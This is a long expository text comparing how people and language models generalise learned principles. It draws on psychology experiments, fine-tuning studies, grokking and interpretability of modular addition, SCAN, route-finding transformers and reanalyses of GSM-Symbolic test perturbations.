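Some psychologists doubted that people reason with general rules. Their best-known evidence was a card puzzle by Peter Wason. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check that every card with an A has a 4 on the back. The answer is the A and the 7, but people often get it wrong. Yet they have no trouble checking whether every sealed envelope has the right stamp, which takes the same logic. Many researchers inferred that people know rules for familiar situations and nothing more general. Smith's remark that ordinary people can see the attraction of a cheap long loan without mathematics fits that view.

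Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tested the effect of directly teaching a general rule, the law of large numbers. It implies that a large random sample is a better guide to a population than a small one. They gave 347 adults and high-school students a set of everyday problems. In one, a man plays two slot machines for a few minutes a day and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. To answer well, a participant has to point out that the old man has far more evidence.

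People without training used some statistical idea in 42% of their answers. A four-page explanation with a demonstration, in which the experimenter drew coloured gumballs from an urn, raised this to 56%. Three worked examples raised it to 54%, and the explanation and examples together raised it to 64%. The quality of the statistical answers also improved. Another group saw only a one-sentence statement of the law and a brief example, and reached 44%, so just drawing people's attention to the law had almost no effect.

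The worked examples all concerned things that people can measure objectively. But they helped about as much with problems about obviously random events, such as the slot machines, and about personal judgments, such as choosing a college. Woodworth and Thorndike's theory would predict the largest gain on the kind of problem that people had practised.

People again found it harder to notice that the rule applied than to use it. Across all the groups, they used statistics in 75% of answers about obviously random events but only 33% of answers about personal judgments. When they did use statistics, the quality of their reasoning did not differ significantly between the kinds of problem.

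The trained groups read in the test booklet that the law might help, so these gains show what people can do with a reminder. Fong and colleagues later tested people completely outside the setting of their training and reported that the benefits of formal statistical training may hold there too. They also found that people with several years of statistics analysed an everyday problem much better than those with less. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett examined graduate students in four subjects and found large effects of training in psychology and medicine.

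People may need examples as well as a rule to apply the rule to new problems. Bassok and Holyoak cite a 1986 study by Cheng and colleagues in which purely formal training in logic did little to improve people's reasoning on unfamiliar problems. People who also saw a few examples could apply the logic to problems with different content.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Researchers can report very different amounts of transfer depending on what they measure. Bassok and Holyoak looked at which method each student used, and by that measure the physics students mostly failed to apply what they had learned to algebra. But a researcher who marked only the final answers would have seen no difference between the groups, because the physics students got 94% of the algebra answers right, the same share as the algebra students got on physics. The physics students used slower methods that they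 had known before the experiment, and the problem that called for a sum took them almost twice as long.

Results also depend on the choice of problems. The rods and the jet have the same formula and both look like schoolwork, while the fortress and the tumour share little except the structure of their solutions. Both pairs count as transfer between fields, but success on the first pair is little evidence of success on the second. Hints, the learner's earlier education and the setting of the test change the results even more. People can therefore argue for wide generalisation by citing Fong's volunteers, or against it by citing the students who memorised three stories.

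### A fair standard for a model

None of these experiments taught present value, so applying their results to loans takes some inference. They do show that most people would fail Smith's standard of using a principle reliably everywhere after one lesson, which is far less teaching than Smith himself has had.

Which people a model should be compared with depends on the claim. If a company offers a model as a financial adviser, customers can reasonably expect it to do as well as a trained adviser, and the fact that undergraduates also overlook things doesn't excuse its mistakes. But if the question is what a model gains from narrow post-training, the fairer comparison is with a student who has just taken a similar course. The student also has years of earlier schooling, so the base model's pre-training shouldn't count as an unfair advantage.

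A fair test would also ask the question both with and without a hint that points to the right principle. People often fail without a hint even when they demonstrably know the idea they need. Failure with the hint is harder to excuse, since 11 of 12 students in the three-story experiment succeeded once they had it. If a model fails only without the hint, its results resemble people's, but the cause may be different.

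Models should be held to a fairly high standard on near transfer. Bassok and Holyoak's university students used their new equations on almost every new problem of the kind they had practised, and on most problems of a kind they hadn't. Bassok and Holyoak also cite earlier work in which algebra beginners couldn't solve even a slightly altered version of an example. Still, a model that had learned to compare loans for a refrigerator, but failed whenever the loan was for a dentist's bill, would be doing worse than a student with a reasonable grounding. The school roof problem doesn't mention a loan or an interest rate, so a model that solved it 40% of the time without a hint would be doing about as well as the students who had memorised only the fortress story.

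## People and models given the same learning task

Several research groups have given people and language models the same task. Most of these tasks test whether a learner can take a pattern learned in one setting and use it in another, though none involves loans. People usually did better than the models, but some of the gaps have more than one explanation.

### Letter puzzles in unfamiliar alphabets

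In a letter-string analogy, a b changes to a c, and the solver must say what g h changes to. Most people answer g i, because the second letter moves one place along the alphabet. The puzzle requires very little knowledge, and a researcher can change the alphabet while keeping the rule.

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (2026), Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues recount the early dispute over letter-string analogies, which concerned models that are now obsolete. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 solved these puzzles better than college students. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tested altered alphabets. GPT-3 did worse with shuffled letters, and GPT models had great difficulty with symbols in place of letters, while people did not. Webb's group replied in 2024 that GPT-4 could handle a new alphabet by writing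 and running a program that converted each letter to its position. Stevenson and her co-authors, who include Mitchell, object that children solve the puzzles very differently. That is true, but the program only does the counting, and GPT-4 presumably still had to work out which rule to apply.

Stevenson and colleagues gave the puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models from 2024, running each model about 55 times. All of them started with the Latin alphabet, moved on to the Greek one, and finished with an invented list of symbols. The five puzzles used the same rules in all three.

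| Share of answers correct | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o did much better than the children in the familiar alphabet and much worse with the symbols, even though every question included the full list in order. Further tests partly explained this. All four models could repeat a symbol from any alphabet, which doesn't depend on the order, but they had trouble moving back one place or forward two places in the symbol list. Claude 3.5 did well in all three alphabets when asked only which symbol came before or after another, but it often failed to find the neighbouring symbol when that was one step in a puzzle.

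Some of the models' mistakes were reasonable answers. If a b changes to a c c, then g h could become g i i, or g c c if the rule is to replace the second letter with two c's. The researchers marked only g i i as correct, because people prefer it. People never gave literal answers like g c c, but GPT-4o gave them 13% of the time. Counting literal answers as correct would raise GPT-4o's overall score from 65% to 78%, above the children's 66% but below the adults' 89%.

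The test also limited each answer to ten tokens (the short pieces of text a model produces one at a time), which left no room for a chain of thought. The symbol list printed in the article does not match two of the five answers, which skip the question mark between { and =. This may be a misprint, since the adults could hardly have scored 89% with the wrong list, and the models' scores also fell when the researchers put the symbols in a different order. The safest conclusion is that 2024 models, answering immediately, were worse than eight-year-olds at using an unfamiliar ordering.

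### New facts and a new verb

In the letter puzzles, the prompt contained everything the models needed, but Smith's prediction is about training, which changes the weights. Two studies have compared people with models that learned the same material through further training.

*Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (Han and McClelland, 2025) uses an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill. Participants learned it from true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as that Kennedy is better than Presley. In training, each pair always appeared in the same order. The test covered every pair in both orders, so only 8 of its 40 statements were familiar.

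Of the 72 participants, 54 learned the original statements well enough to stay in the analysis, and they got about 88% of the test right. The researchers also fine-tuned three models, each with roughly 70 billion weights, using 75 passes through the statements. The models scored perfectly on the statements they had learned, better than the people did, but got only about 76% of the whole test right. They performed at chance when a statement reversed the order of a familiar pair.

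In the refrigerator loan example, the equivalent would be a model that is trained to output that the short loan costs more than the long one, but then answers at chance when asked whether the long loan costs more than the short one. This is a more basic failure than failing at near transfer to a dentist's bill.

The most successful people combined the separate statements into one ranked list, without being asked to, and consulted it during the test. On average, they scored about ten percentage points higher than the others, and they were faster on many of the new statements. They reported this strategy in a questionnaire after the test, so some people who did well may have overstated how clearly they had the list in mind. But their response times support their account, since they took about as long over new statements as over familiar ones.

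One of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, answered almost perfectly when Han and McClelland put the ranked list in its prompt. So it could already work out that if A is better than B, then B is worse than A. Fine-tuning taught it the statements, but it didn't learn to build the list from them or apply this logic to them. The training did little to encourage either, because the model could succeed by repeating eight answers.

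*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (Wilson and Frank, 2026) tested learning with an invented verb, "blork." Participants learned from active sentences which nouns could blork which other nouns. In the first experiment, white things blorked red things, as in "The egg has always blorked the tomato." No English verb works like this, so the sentences gave little clue to the meaning. The test included passive sentences, where the tomato has to come first and the egg last.

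Forty people placed the nouns about as accurately in passive sentences as in active ones, although they had never seen the verb in the passive. All the fine-tuned models did worse on the passives. A second experiment, with another forty people and sentences about buildings "blorking" vehicles (a made-up verb), gave the same results. The researchers had chosen the models' training settings by checking performance on a separate set of passive sentences, which should have helped the models.

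A third experiment, with models only, used people as the blorkers and drinks as the things they blorked, which made "blork" resemble "drink" or "sip". Several models then did at least as well on passive sentences as on active ones. Wilson and Frank infer that these models treated "blork" like verbs they already knew. Students in Gick and Holyoak's experiments also transferred a solution more readily when the new problem resembled the old one, but Wilson and Frank's human participants could work from the grammar alone.

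The largest of these models had only 2.8 billion weights, so the results may not hold for a system like GPT-5. But they do show that a model can fail to extend a new word to a construction that it uses correctly with thousands of other words.

### A single example and a new room

The number game tests how much someone infers from very few examples. A participant sees one or more numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and judges which other numbers up to 100 belong to the same concept. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared people's answers from a 2016 dataset with those of OpenAI's o1-mini on 255 sets of examples.

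Given only the number 15, people also accepted nearby numbers and multiples of 5, while o1-mini mostly stuck to 15. With three examples, both clearly followed mathematical rules. Bazigaran and Sohn explain the difference using Bayes' rule, which scores a concept h after seeing examples X:

P(h | X) ∝ P(X | h) × P(h)

The prior, P(h), is how plausible the concept seemed beforehand, and the likelihood, P(X | h), is how probable the examples are if the concept is right. If someone picks n examples at random from a concept with |h| members, the likelihood is 1/|h|ⁿ, so narrower concepts have higher likelihoods. For the examples 2 and 8, "powers of two" has six members between 2 and 64 and a likelihood of 1/36, while "even numbers" has fifty members and a likelihood of 1/2,500.

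For the single example 15, the narrowest concept, "only 15", has a likelihood of 1, while "multiples of 5" has a likelihood of 1/20. A learner who considers only likelihood will therefore never generalize beyond the example. People apparently give more weight to the prior, and they average over several plausible concepts instead of choosing one. The version of the formula without the prior fit o1-mini better than the other versions did, but it fit people worst.

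This is a difference in inductive bias rather than accuracy, because the game has no right answers. "Only 15" is a cautious reply to an odd question. When Bazigaran and Sohn estimated how strongly people and o1-mini favoured mathematical rules over ranges of nearby numbers, o1-mini scored 1, the maximum, and people scored 0.9. This complicates the idea that people learn rules while models rely on resemblance, but three other models behaved less systematically, so o1-mini may not be typical.

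*Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a task that requires exploration. A virtual room has seven levers and a locked door. Pushing the right two levers in the right order opens the door, and there are three solutions to find in 30 attempts. In some rooms, one lever makes three others usable, while in other rooms, any of three levers makes the same final lever usable. The levers' positions and colours change from room to room, but someone who has learned the pattern can use it again.

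The researchers compared four models with 80 people from a 2018 experiment. The table gives the average number of attempts with and without earlier experience of a room that had the same pattern.

| | First room | After an earlier room |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 |

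Only the people and Gemini improved by more than chance could easily explain, and they improved at different stages. People needed an average of 5.0 attempts to find the first solution in the new room, instead of 9.0. None of the models got significantly faster at this, but once Gemini had found one solution, it needed 1.1 attempts to find the next, compared with 3.3 before. DeepSeek also got faster at that stage. Xiang and colleagues conclude that people use an earlier pattern immediately, while models first need some experience of the new room.

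The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Gemini found its first solution in 4.8 attempts without an earlier room, slightly fewer than people needed after one, so it could improve much less than they could. People also explored the earlier room themselves, while the models read a list of its solutions in their prompt, so part of people's improvement could have come from practice with levers and doors. A control group of people who only read the list would help test this.

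### Pickles, cacti and product design

In a study of product design, models did better at carrying over a deeper pattern. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026), 140 people and seven models proposed new features for everyday products. Half of the people, and the models in half of their runs, had to borrow a property from a randomly chosen source, such as a pickle or a cactus. The other half started from an unmet need.

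Many people borrowed what the source looked like, giving the car green, bumpy paint when the source was a pickle and the backpack thorns when it was a cactus. The models tended to borrow how the source worked, proposing a car coating with tiny capsules of brine to seal scratches and a backpack whose fine spines collected drinking water from the air. One of the researchers scored all 1,400 borrowed ideas on a scale from surface to structure. The models' ideas were mostly near the structural end, and the people's were mostly near the surface end.

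No second person checked those scores, and the scorer knew what the study was about. But ratings from about a thousand outsiders provide some independent support. Among the most original borrowed ideas, they rated the models' ideas 0.8 points more useful than the people's on a five-point scale. This would make sense if the people had often copied an appearance that did nothing for the product.

Both people and models were instructed to use the source, so the study tests transfer with a strong hint. The models' training data might also have included descriptions of materials that imitate cacti, in which case the models would be recalling a connection instead of making it. And people who have to invent ten products for an online survey may settle for superficial ideas, such as a green car. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that models can copy only surface features.

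### How much the comparisons can support

Some of the human scores depend on who stayed in the analysis. Han and McClelland excluded a quarter of their participants, and Wilson and Frank excluded 38 of 118, mostly because they hadn't learned the material well enough. This is sensible when studying what people do with something they have learned, but it means the results describe successful learners, who probably included the more motivated people. Low effort from boredom could explain poor results in people but not in models.

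Prior knowledge can favour either people or models. The children had years of experience with sequences of objects before they saw the symbol list, while the models had read far more about product design than any participant. Format also matters. When Xiang and colleagues added pictures to the text description of the room, GPT-5.2's average rose from 15.8 attempts to 24.1. That change is larger than the gap between GPT-5.2 and people in the text version, so results from one format don't support a general ranking of people and models.

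The models also differ too much in age and size to show a trend. Larger models did better on the symbol puzzles, and in the later lever study the best model found every solution in every room, while people succeeded 65% of the time. But researchers would have to repeat the older experiments with newer models to know whether the gaps in those experiments have closed.

The clearest failures came from the two studies that changed the models' weights, and at least one of those models succeeded when the same information was in its prompt. Where the lesson is stored may therefore matter more than whether the learner is a person or a model. Testing this would require separate experiments.

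The comparisons support a narrower criticism than Smith's. People were better at using something they had just learned when the new material was unlike anything familiar. The models depended more on a resemblance to what they already knew, or on having the lesson in a convenient form. But they learned more than the answers to their examples. Some extended a new verb to the passive when its meaning was easy to guess, and Gemini used the pattern from one room to open the door in another.

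Han and McClelland's result is closest to what Smith predicted, because their models could not even reverse a statement they had learned perfectly. But those models trained on a few invented facts, always in the same word order.

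## Small models trained from scratch on known data

Han and McClelland knew every chess statement they had taught their models, but not everything in the models' pre-training data. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with random weights and generating all the training data themselves. They can then check whether a test case is new and say exactly how it differs from the training cases.

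The tasks are tiny and none involves money, but they can show whether training on examples ever produces a principle, and what makes this more or less likely.

### From memorised sums to a general method

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock, and modulo 113, 100 + 50 is 37. Each number was a separate symbol with no digits, so a network could learn that 38 comes after 37 only from how the two symbols were used in the training examples.

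Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a network on addition modulo 113, using 30% (about 3,800) of the 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible sums and testing it on the rest. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the same training sums, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Anyone who had stopped training before that rise would have concluded that the network had only memorised its examples.

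Researchers call this delayed success grokking. In the most extreme case that Power and colleagues reported, a network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It learned that half in under 1,000 steps but needed nearly a million to answer the other half correctly, with very little progress on it before step 100,000.

Grokking doesn't always happen. For the operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised, even when trained on 95% of the table. When grokking did happen, it took much longer with smaller training sets. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, helped more than anything else Power and colleagues tried. The division network grokked without weight decay, but Nanda's networks never grokked without it or a similar restraint.

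### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues also found that their network, given two numbers a and b, treats each as an angle and adds the angles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113.

1. The first set of weights converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.
2. The middle layers combine these values to get the cosine and sine of the sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

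   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. For each possible answer c, the output weights calculate cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. The network does this at five frequencies and adds up the results.

A single frequency would not clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network's other frequencies were 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is off by 8 scores about 1.4.

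The researchers tested this explanation by deleting parts of the network's calculation. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to no better than chance, while removing all the other frequencies improved it slightly.

They also found that the general method had developed gradually, well before the jump in test accuracy. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised answers interfered with this method at first, and test accuracy jumped when weight decay removed them. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes two competing circuits (groups of weights that together carry out a procedure), one that generalises and one that memorises.

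This network learned a principle without being told how addition works, since it gets the right answer across a whole class of cases, including about 8,900 it never saw. But the class is small, and the test was in-distribution because the unseen sums were a random part of the same table. The network has no symbol for 113 or any larger number. This is like passing the test of new amounts in the loan example.

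These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, and later work has qualified them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit for the same task. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. The long delay in grokking therefore depends on how researchers set up the training, and isn't a necessary stage in learning a rule.

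### New combinations of known words

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni designed a harder test, SCAN, in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A network reads a simple command and outputs the actions, so "jump" becomes JUMP and "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. In one version, the training data use "walk", "run" and "look" in many kinds of command, but "jump" only by itself. The network then has to carry out commands such as "jump twice".

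The networks of the time did almost perfectly when the test commands were a random sample of all commands. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that these networks did very poorly on new combinations and on commands that required longer action sequences than any in training. Lake and Baroni concluded that neural networks could not yet learn a new word and immediately use it in new sentences, as a person can with an invented adjective like "daxy".

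The networks' failure is consistent with their training data, where "jump" never appears with another word, so a network that treats it as a complete command fits every example. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) similarly argued that the networks had learned biases present in the data. Wilson and Frank's models had a similar problem with "blork", which appeared only in active sentences in their training data. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) went further and argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation.

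In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni, who had designed SCAN six years earlier, trained a network on a constantly changing stream of tasks that all required it to combine familiar parts in new ways. They report that it became about as systematic as people. An answer memorised in one task is little use in the next, so this kind of training favours networks that learn how to recombine parts.

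The result shows that the failures on SCAN were not an inherent limit of neural networks. It doesn't show that ordinary training is enough, because this network had practised the skill the researchers were testing. But people practise too, as Bassok and Holyoak's algebra students did with word problems.

### Unseen maps and longer routes

The SCAN networks failed on new combinations and on longer outputs. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested these two kinds of novelty separately in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, presented at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They trained small transformers to find the shortest route between two points on a grid with some streets blocked.

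The model first learned which points were neighbours from random walks on all the maps. It then learned from shortest routes on a single map of 2,000 points. The researchers tested it on three other maps that shared no points with that one.

*Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, which describes a test of the same kind, compares this to someone who has learned to find shortest routes in New York and then receives a map of Paris. But the model's training had included the streets of the test maps, though no shortest routes on them, so a closer comparison would be a New Yorker who has already spent weeks wandering around Paris.

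The model found a route more than 90% of the time. A model that saw only a fifth of the available training examples still averaged 94%. Because the points were all different, it could not have been repeating routes from training.

The model did much worse on routes longer than any it had trained on, as the table shows. The researchers also split each of these routes into two halves, both within the training range, and asked the model for each half separately.

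| | 21 to 30 steps | 31 to 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77% | 53% |
| Both halves correct when asked separately | 85% | 80% |
| Whole route correct, when both halves were | 81% | 59% |

Each split was at a point on a shortest route, so joining two correct halves always gives a correct whole. A model that joined its correct halves would have succeeded on at least 80% of the longest routes, instead of 53%. Most of the drop between the two columns comes from routes whose halves the model could already solve. Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability: the model can apply the rule but becomes unreliable when it has to apply it repeatedly.

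Present value is repetitive in the same way, with one term for every payment. A small model trained on loans of up to 24 payments might discount the payments correctly whether the loan is for a car, a roof or a dentist's bill, and still make mistakes on a loan with 240 payments. Nobody has run this experiment, but it would be a fair test of the narrow form of Smith's prediction.

### What improved the route-finding

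The choice of training examples made a large difference. With the same small number of examples, a model that saw one solution to each of many questions scored 94% on the new maps, while a model that saw 32 solutions to each of fewer questions scored 82%. When the questions included few of the training map's points, adding more combinations of those points couldn't make up for the missing ones. Someone training a model on a thousand loan examples should probably make each one a different loan rather than repeat fewer loans with varied solutions.

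The models needed some longer examples to handle longer routes. When the researchers added a few routes of 32 or 34 steps, about 1% of the training data, success on 30-step routes rose to nearly 90%. Routes of 22 or 24 steps helped only a little, even at 12% of the data, and routes of 80 steps made performance worse. This partly supports Smith, since the models did not extend the rule to longer routes without longer examples. But they needed only a few, and did not have to be trained on each question individually.

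Tong and colleagues used RL to reward the model with 1 for a correct shortest route and 0 for anything else. The best RL model never beat the best SFT model, either on new maps or on longer routes. However, SFT models got worse after too many passes through the same data, while RL models held steady. Tong and colleagues point out that in this task, finding a correct route is nearly as easy as checking one. They expect RL to help more where good answers are hard to produce but easy to check.

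The researchers also tried using more computation at answer time, by having the model produce ten routes and keeping either the most common or the shortest. This raised the success rate at every route length, but the rate still fell steeply as routes got longer.

All these models gave their routes without a chain of thought, so the study doesn't show how well they would handle long routes if they could reason in writing. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) describes models that did write out their reasoning on a similar task. Some learned from the most efficient reasoning possible, and others from longer reasoning that included wrong turns and backtracking. With the same amount of training text, the models trained on inefficient reasoning did better on new networks of routes. Padding the reasoning with arbitrary repetition didn't help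 and sometimes hurt, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. The form of the worked examples therefore affects how well models apply what they learned to new problems, as it did for Bassok and Holyoak's physics students.

### Which comes first, the rule or the examples

Grokking suggests that networks memorise first and find the rule later, if at all, but the order can also be reversed. In *The two clocks and the innovation window*, Wang, Finn and Liu (2026) mainly studied diffusion models, which are not language models and generate images by gradually removing noise. Each image had 36 black or white cells, divided into groups of equal size. The rule was that every group must contain an even number of black cells.

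The rule becomes more complex as the groups get larger. In a group of two, the colour of one cell determines the colour of the other, but in a group of six, a model has no information about the sixth cell unless it combines the colours of the other five.

The researchers recorded when a model's images began to obey the rule and when the model began to copy its training images. Between those points, the model produced new images that obeyed the rule. With 4,096 training images, models learned the rule after roughly 1,000 steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. Copying began at about the same time whatever the rule was, at around 460,000 steps according to the researchers' formula.

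The more complex the rule, therefore, the less time there is between a model learning it and starting to copy the training examples, and if the rule is complex enough, there is no time at all. No model learned the rule for groups of nine or more within a million steps, and most of the valid images those models produced were copies. More data can give a model time to learn the rule by delaying the copying. With groups of six, models trained on 1,024 or 2,048 images memorised them without learning the rule, while some models trained on 4,096 or more learned it.

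Wang and colleagues found little sign that the models invented new valid groups rather than combining familiar groups into new images. This is weak evidence that they can't, because the models had almost no new groups left to invent. With 4,096 training images, nearly every valid group of up to twelve cells already occurs in the data.

The researchers repeated the experiment with small GPT-style transformers, which produce cells one at a time, as a language model produces text. The pattern was the same, but everything happened sooner. By their formula, memorisation starts after about 6,700 steps for 4,096 examples, so the interval was much shorter.

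### When more data slows learning

More data helped in those experiments by delaying memorisation. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026), more data sometimes also delayed learning of the rule. Small transformers learned to fill in a table of scores that compares two strings of five letters, using a fixed procedure from genetics. They reached high accuracy on new strings in the fewest training updates with a medium-sized dataset. With larger datasets, they needed more updates but fewer passes through the data. These results are averages that exclude runs that never reached the target accuracy.

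To find out why, So and colleagues turned to a simpler task called Rule 90. It starts with a row of 20 cells, each 0 or 1. In the next row, a cell is 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1, and 0 otherwise. If the starting cells are random, knowing only one neighbour doesn't help predict the result, so a network can't easily start improving its guesses.

However, a small random dataset contains accidental patterns. One neighbour may happen to predict the result slightly better than chance, which gives the network a signal to learn from. As the dataset grows, these patterns average out and the network loses that signal.

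The researchers tested this by training on rows with 13 to 15 ones. If a cell's left neighbour is 1 in such a row, its right neighbour usually is too, so the new cell is 0 about two-thirds of the time. With large datasets, networks trained on these rows learned the full rule in far fewer updates, even though they were tested on random rows. These rows also differ from random ones in other ways, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause.

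In Rule 90, a pattern that held only by accident in the training data helped the network reach the real rule. The pattern didn't get every training example right, so learning the real rule could still reduce the network's errors. The star and moon network, by contrast, could get every example right from location alone. This may be why a shortcut that fits every training example, such as comparing totals on loans with equal terms, is more harmful than one that doesn't.

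Some kinds of generalisation take longer to appear than others. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on facts about two groups of invented entities whose relationships followed the same pattern. The models first fitted the training facts, then combined pairs of facts to reach new conclusions, and only later matched entities in one group with their counterparts in the other. This last step resembles matching a general's army to a doctor's rays. The matching ability failed under strong weight decay, and some models acquired it and then lost it. The standard version had ten entities in each group and held back only a tenth of the matches, so each run tested very few.

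### What carries over to large models

These experiments show that training on examples can produce more than case-specific answers. The addition network learned a general method from sums alone, and the route-finding model applied its rule to maps where it had never seen a shortest route. The experiments don't show that GPT-5 or Claude learned present value the same way.

The numbers from these small models don't apply to large ones. Nanda's network went through the same few thousand sums 40,000 times and, unlike a large model in pre-training, had nothing else to learn. Nobody knows how many steps a large model needs to learn discounting by extrapolating from coloured cells. So and colleagues say that their own findings need testing on larger models.

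Tong and colleagues ran a first test of some of the lessons about data on a pre-trained model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights, on roughly 1,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. Its accuracy on one category of problems rose from 70% to 82% when the examples covered as many combinations of operations as possible, but only to 72% when they covered fewer problems with ten solutions each. Physics problems showed a similar but smaller difference. The model may have seen some of these problems in pre-training, since the collection dates from 2019, but that would not explain why one choice of examples worked better than the other.

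The results on timing are harder to apply to post-training. Trainers who repeatedly correct a model on a single refrigerator loan are using the smallest possible dataset, and small networks trained on so little data memorise it rather than generalise. But experiments that start from random weights can't measure the advantage a base model gets from pre-training. Han and McClelland's reversed chess statements showed that this advantage is not always enough.

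## Familiar test questions with the details changed

Outsiders rarely know what is in a large model's training data, so unlike the researchers in the small-model experiments, they can't be sure that a test question is new to the model. Many popular test questions are on the internet. Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, can raise a model's score even if the model has learned nothing that carries over to other questions.

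One way around this is to take a familiar question and change details that shouldn't affect the method. A model that has learned the method should do about as well as before, while one that has memorised the answer or relies on the wording should do worse. The table shows an invented question and four altered versions.

| Version | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Maya buys 6 boxes of 8 tiles and breaks 5 tiles. How many whole tiles does she have? | 43 |
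| New names | Omar buys 6 crates of 8 bulbs and breaks 5 bulbs. How many whole bulbs does he have? | 43 |
| New numbers | Maya buys 7 boxes of 12 tiles and breaks 9 tiles. How many whole tiles does she have? | 75 |
| Irrelevant clause | The original question, plus "Four of the boxes are blue." | 43 |
| New convention | The original question, with all numbers in base 9 | 47 |

In base 9, "47" means four nines and seven ones, which is the same quantity as 43.

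Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4 and other models on familiar tasks with changed conventions, such as adding in base 9 and judging chess openings in which the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. The models generally did better than chance, but much worse than under the usual conventions. This result is hard to interpret, because people who have used base 10 all their lives would also slow down and make mistakes in base 9.

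### New names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school mathematics problems, into templates. They generated 50 versions of each question with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Most models did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o and larger for several small models, such as Gemma2-9B.

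Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that test questions had leaked into the models' training data. They also proposed a broader explanation, that models cannot reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

Part of the evidence in "GSM-Symbolic" was that scores varied a good deal between sets of 100 questions that differed only in names and numbers. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. But if a model has an 80% chance of getting any question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such sets would differ by about 18 points through luck alone. The gap expected from luck is actually somewhat smaller, since some questions are easy in every version. The variation does show that a model can get one version of a question right and another wrong, but a person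 who makes occasional slips can do the same.

ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2024) called for confidence intervals and hypothesis tests in this kind of research. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, applied such tests to 20 of the original models. Their basic model was

log[p/(1 − p)] = a + bV + u

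Here p is the chance of a right answer, V is 0 for an original question and 1 for an altered one, and u accounts for the difficulty of each template. If altering the question makes no difference, b is 0. Only 8 of the 20 models had a b significantly different from 0.

The altered questions also contained larger numbers. To measure the difference, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. For Maya's tiles, the original 6, 8 and 5 give 2.38, while the altered 7, 12 and 9 give 2.88. After they controlled for number size, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Those models may have had trouble with arithmetic rather than with the method.

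The remaining problems differed by model. One small model, phi-2, stopped doing worse on altered questions when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. Another, gemma-2b, stopped doing worse when its worked examples listed the known quantities under a heading, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation except reliance on learned patterns.

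This reanalysis weakens the original claim without refuting it. With only one original version of each question, the baseline is imprecise, so a real drop could easily fail to reach significance. Chance alone would also produce about one significant result in 20, not eight. But the models all answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the altered ones, many models would show a drop for the same reason, and their agreement would add little evidence.

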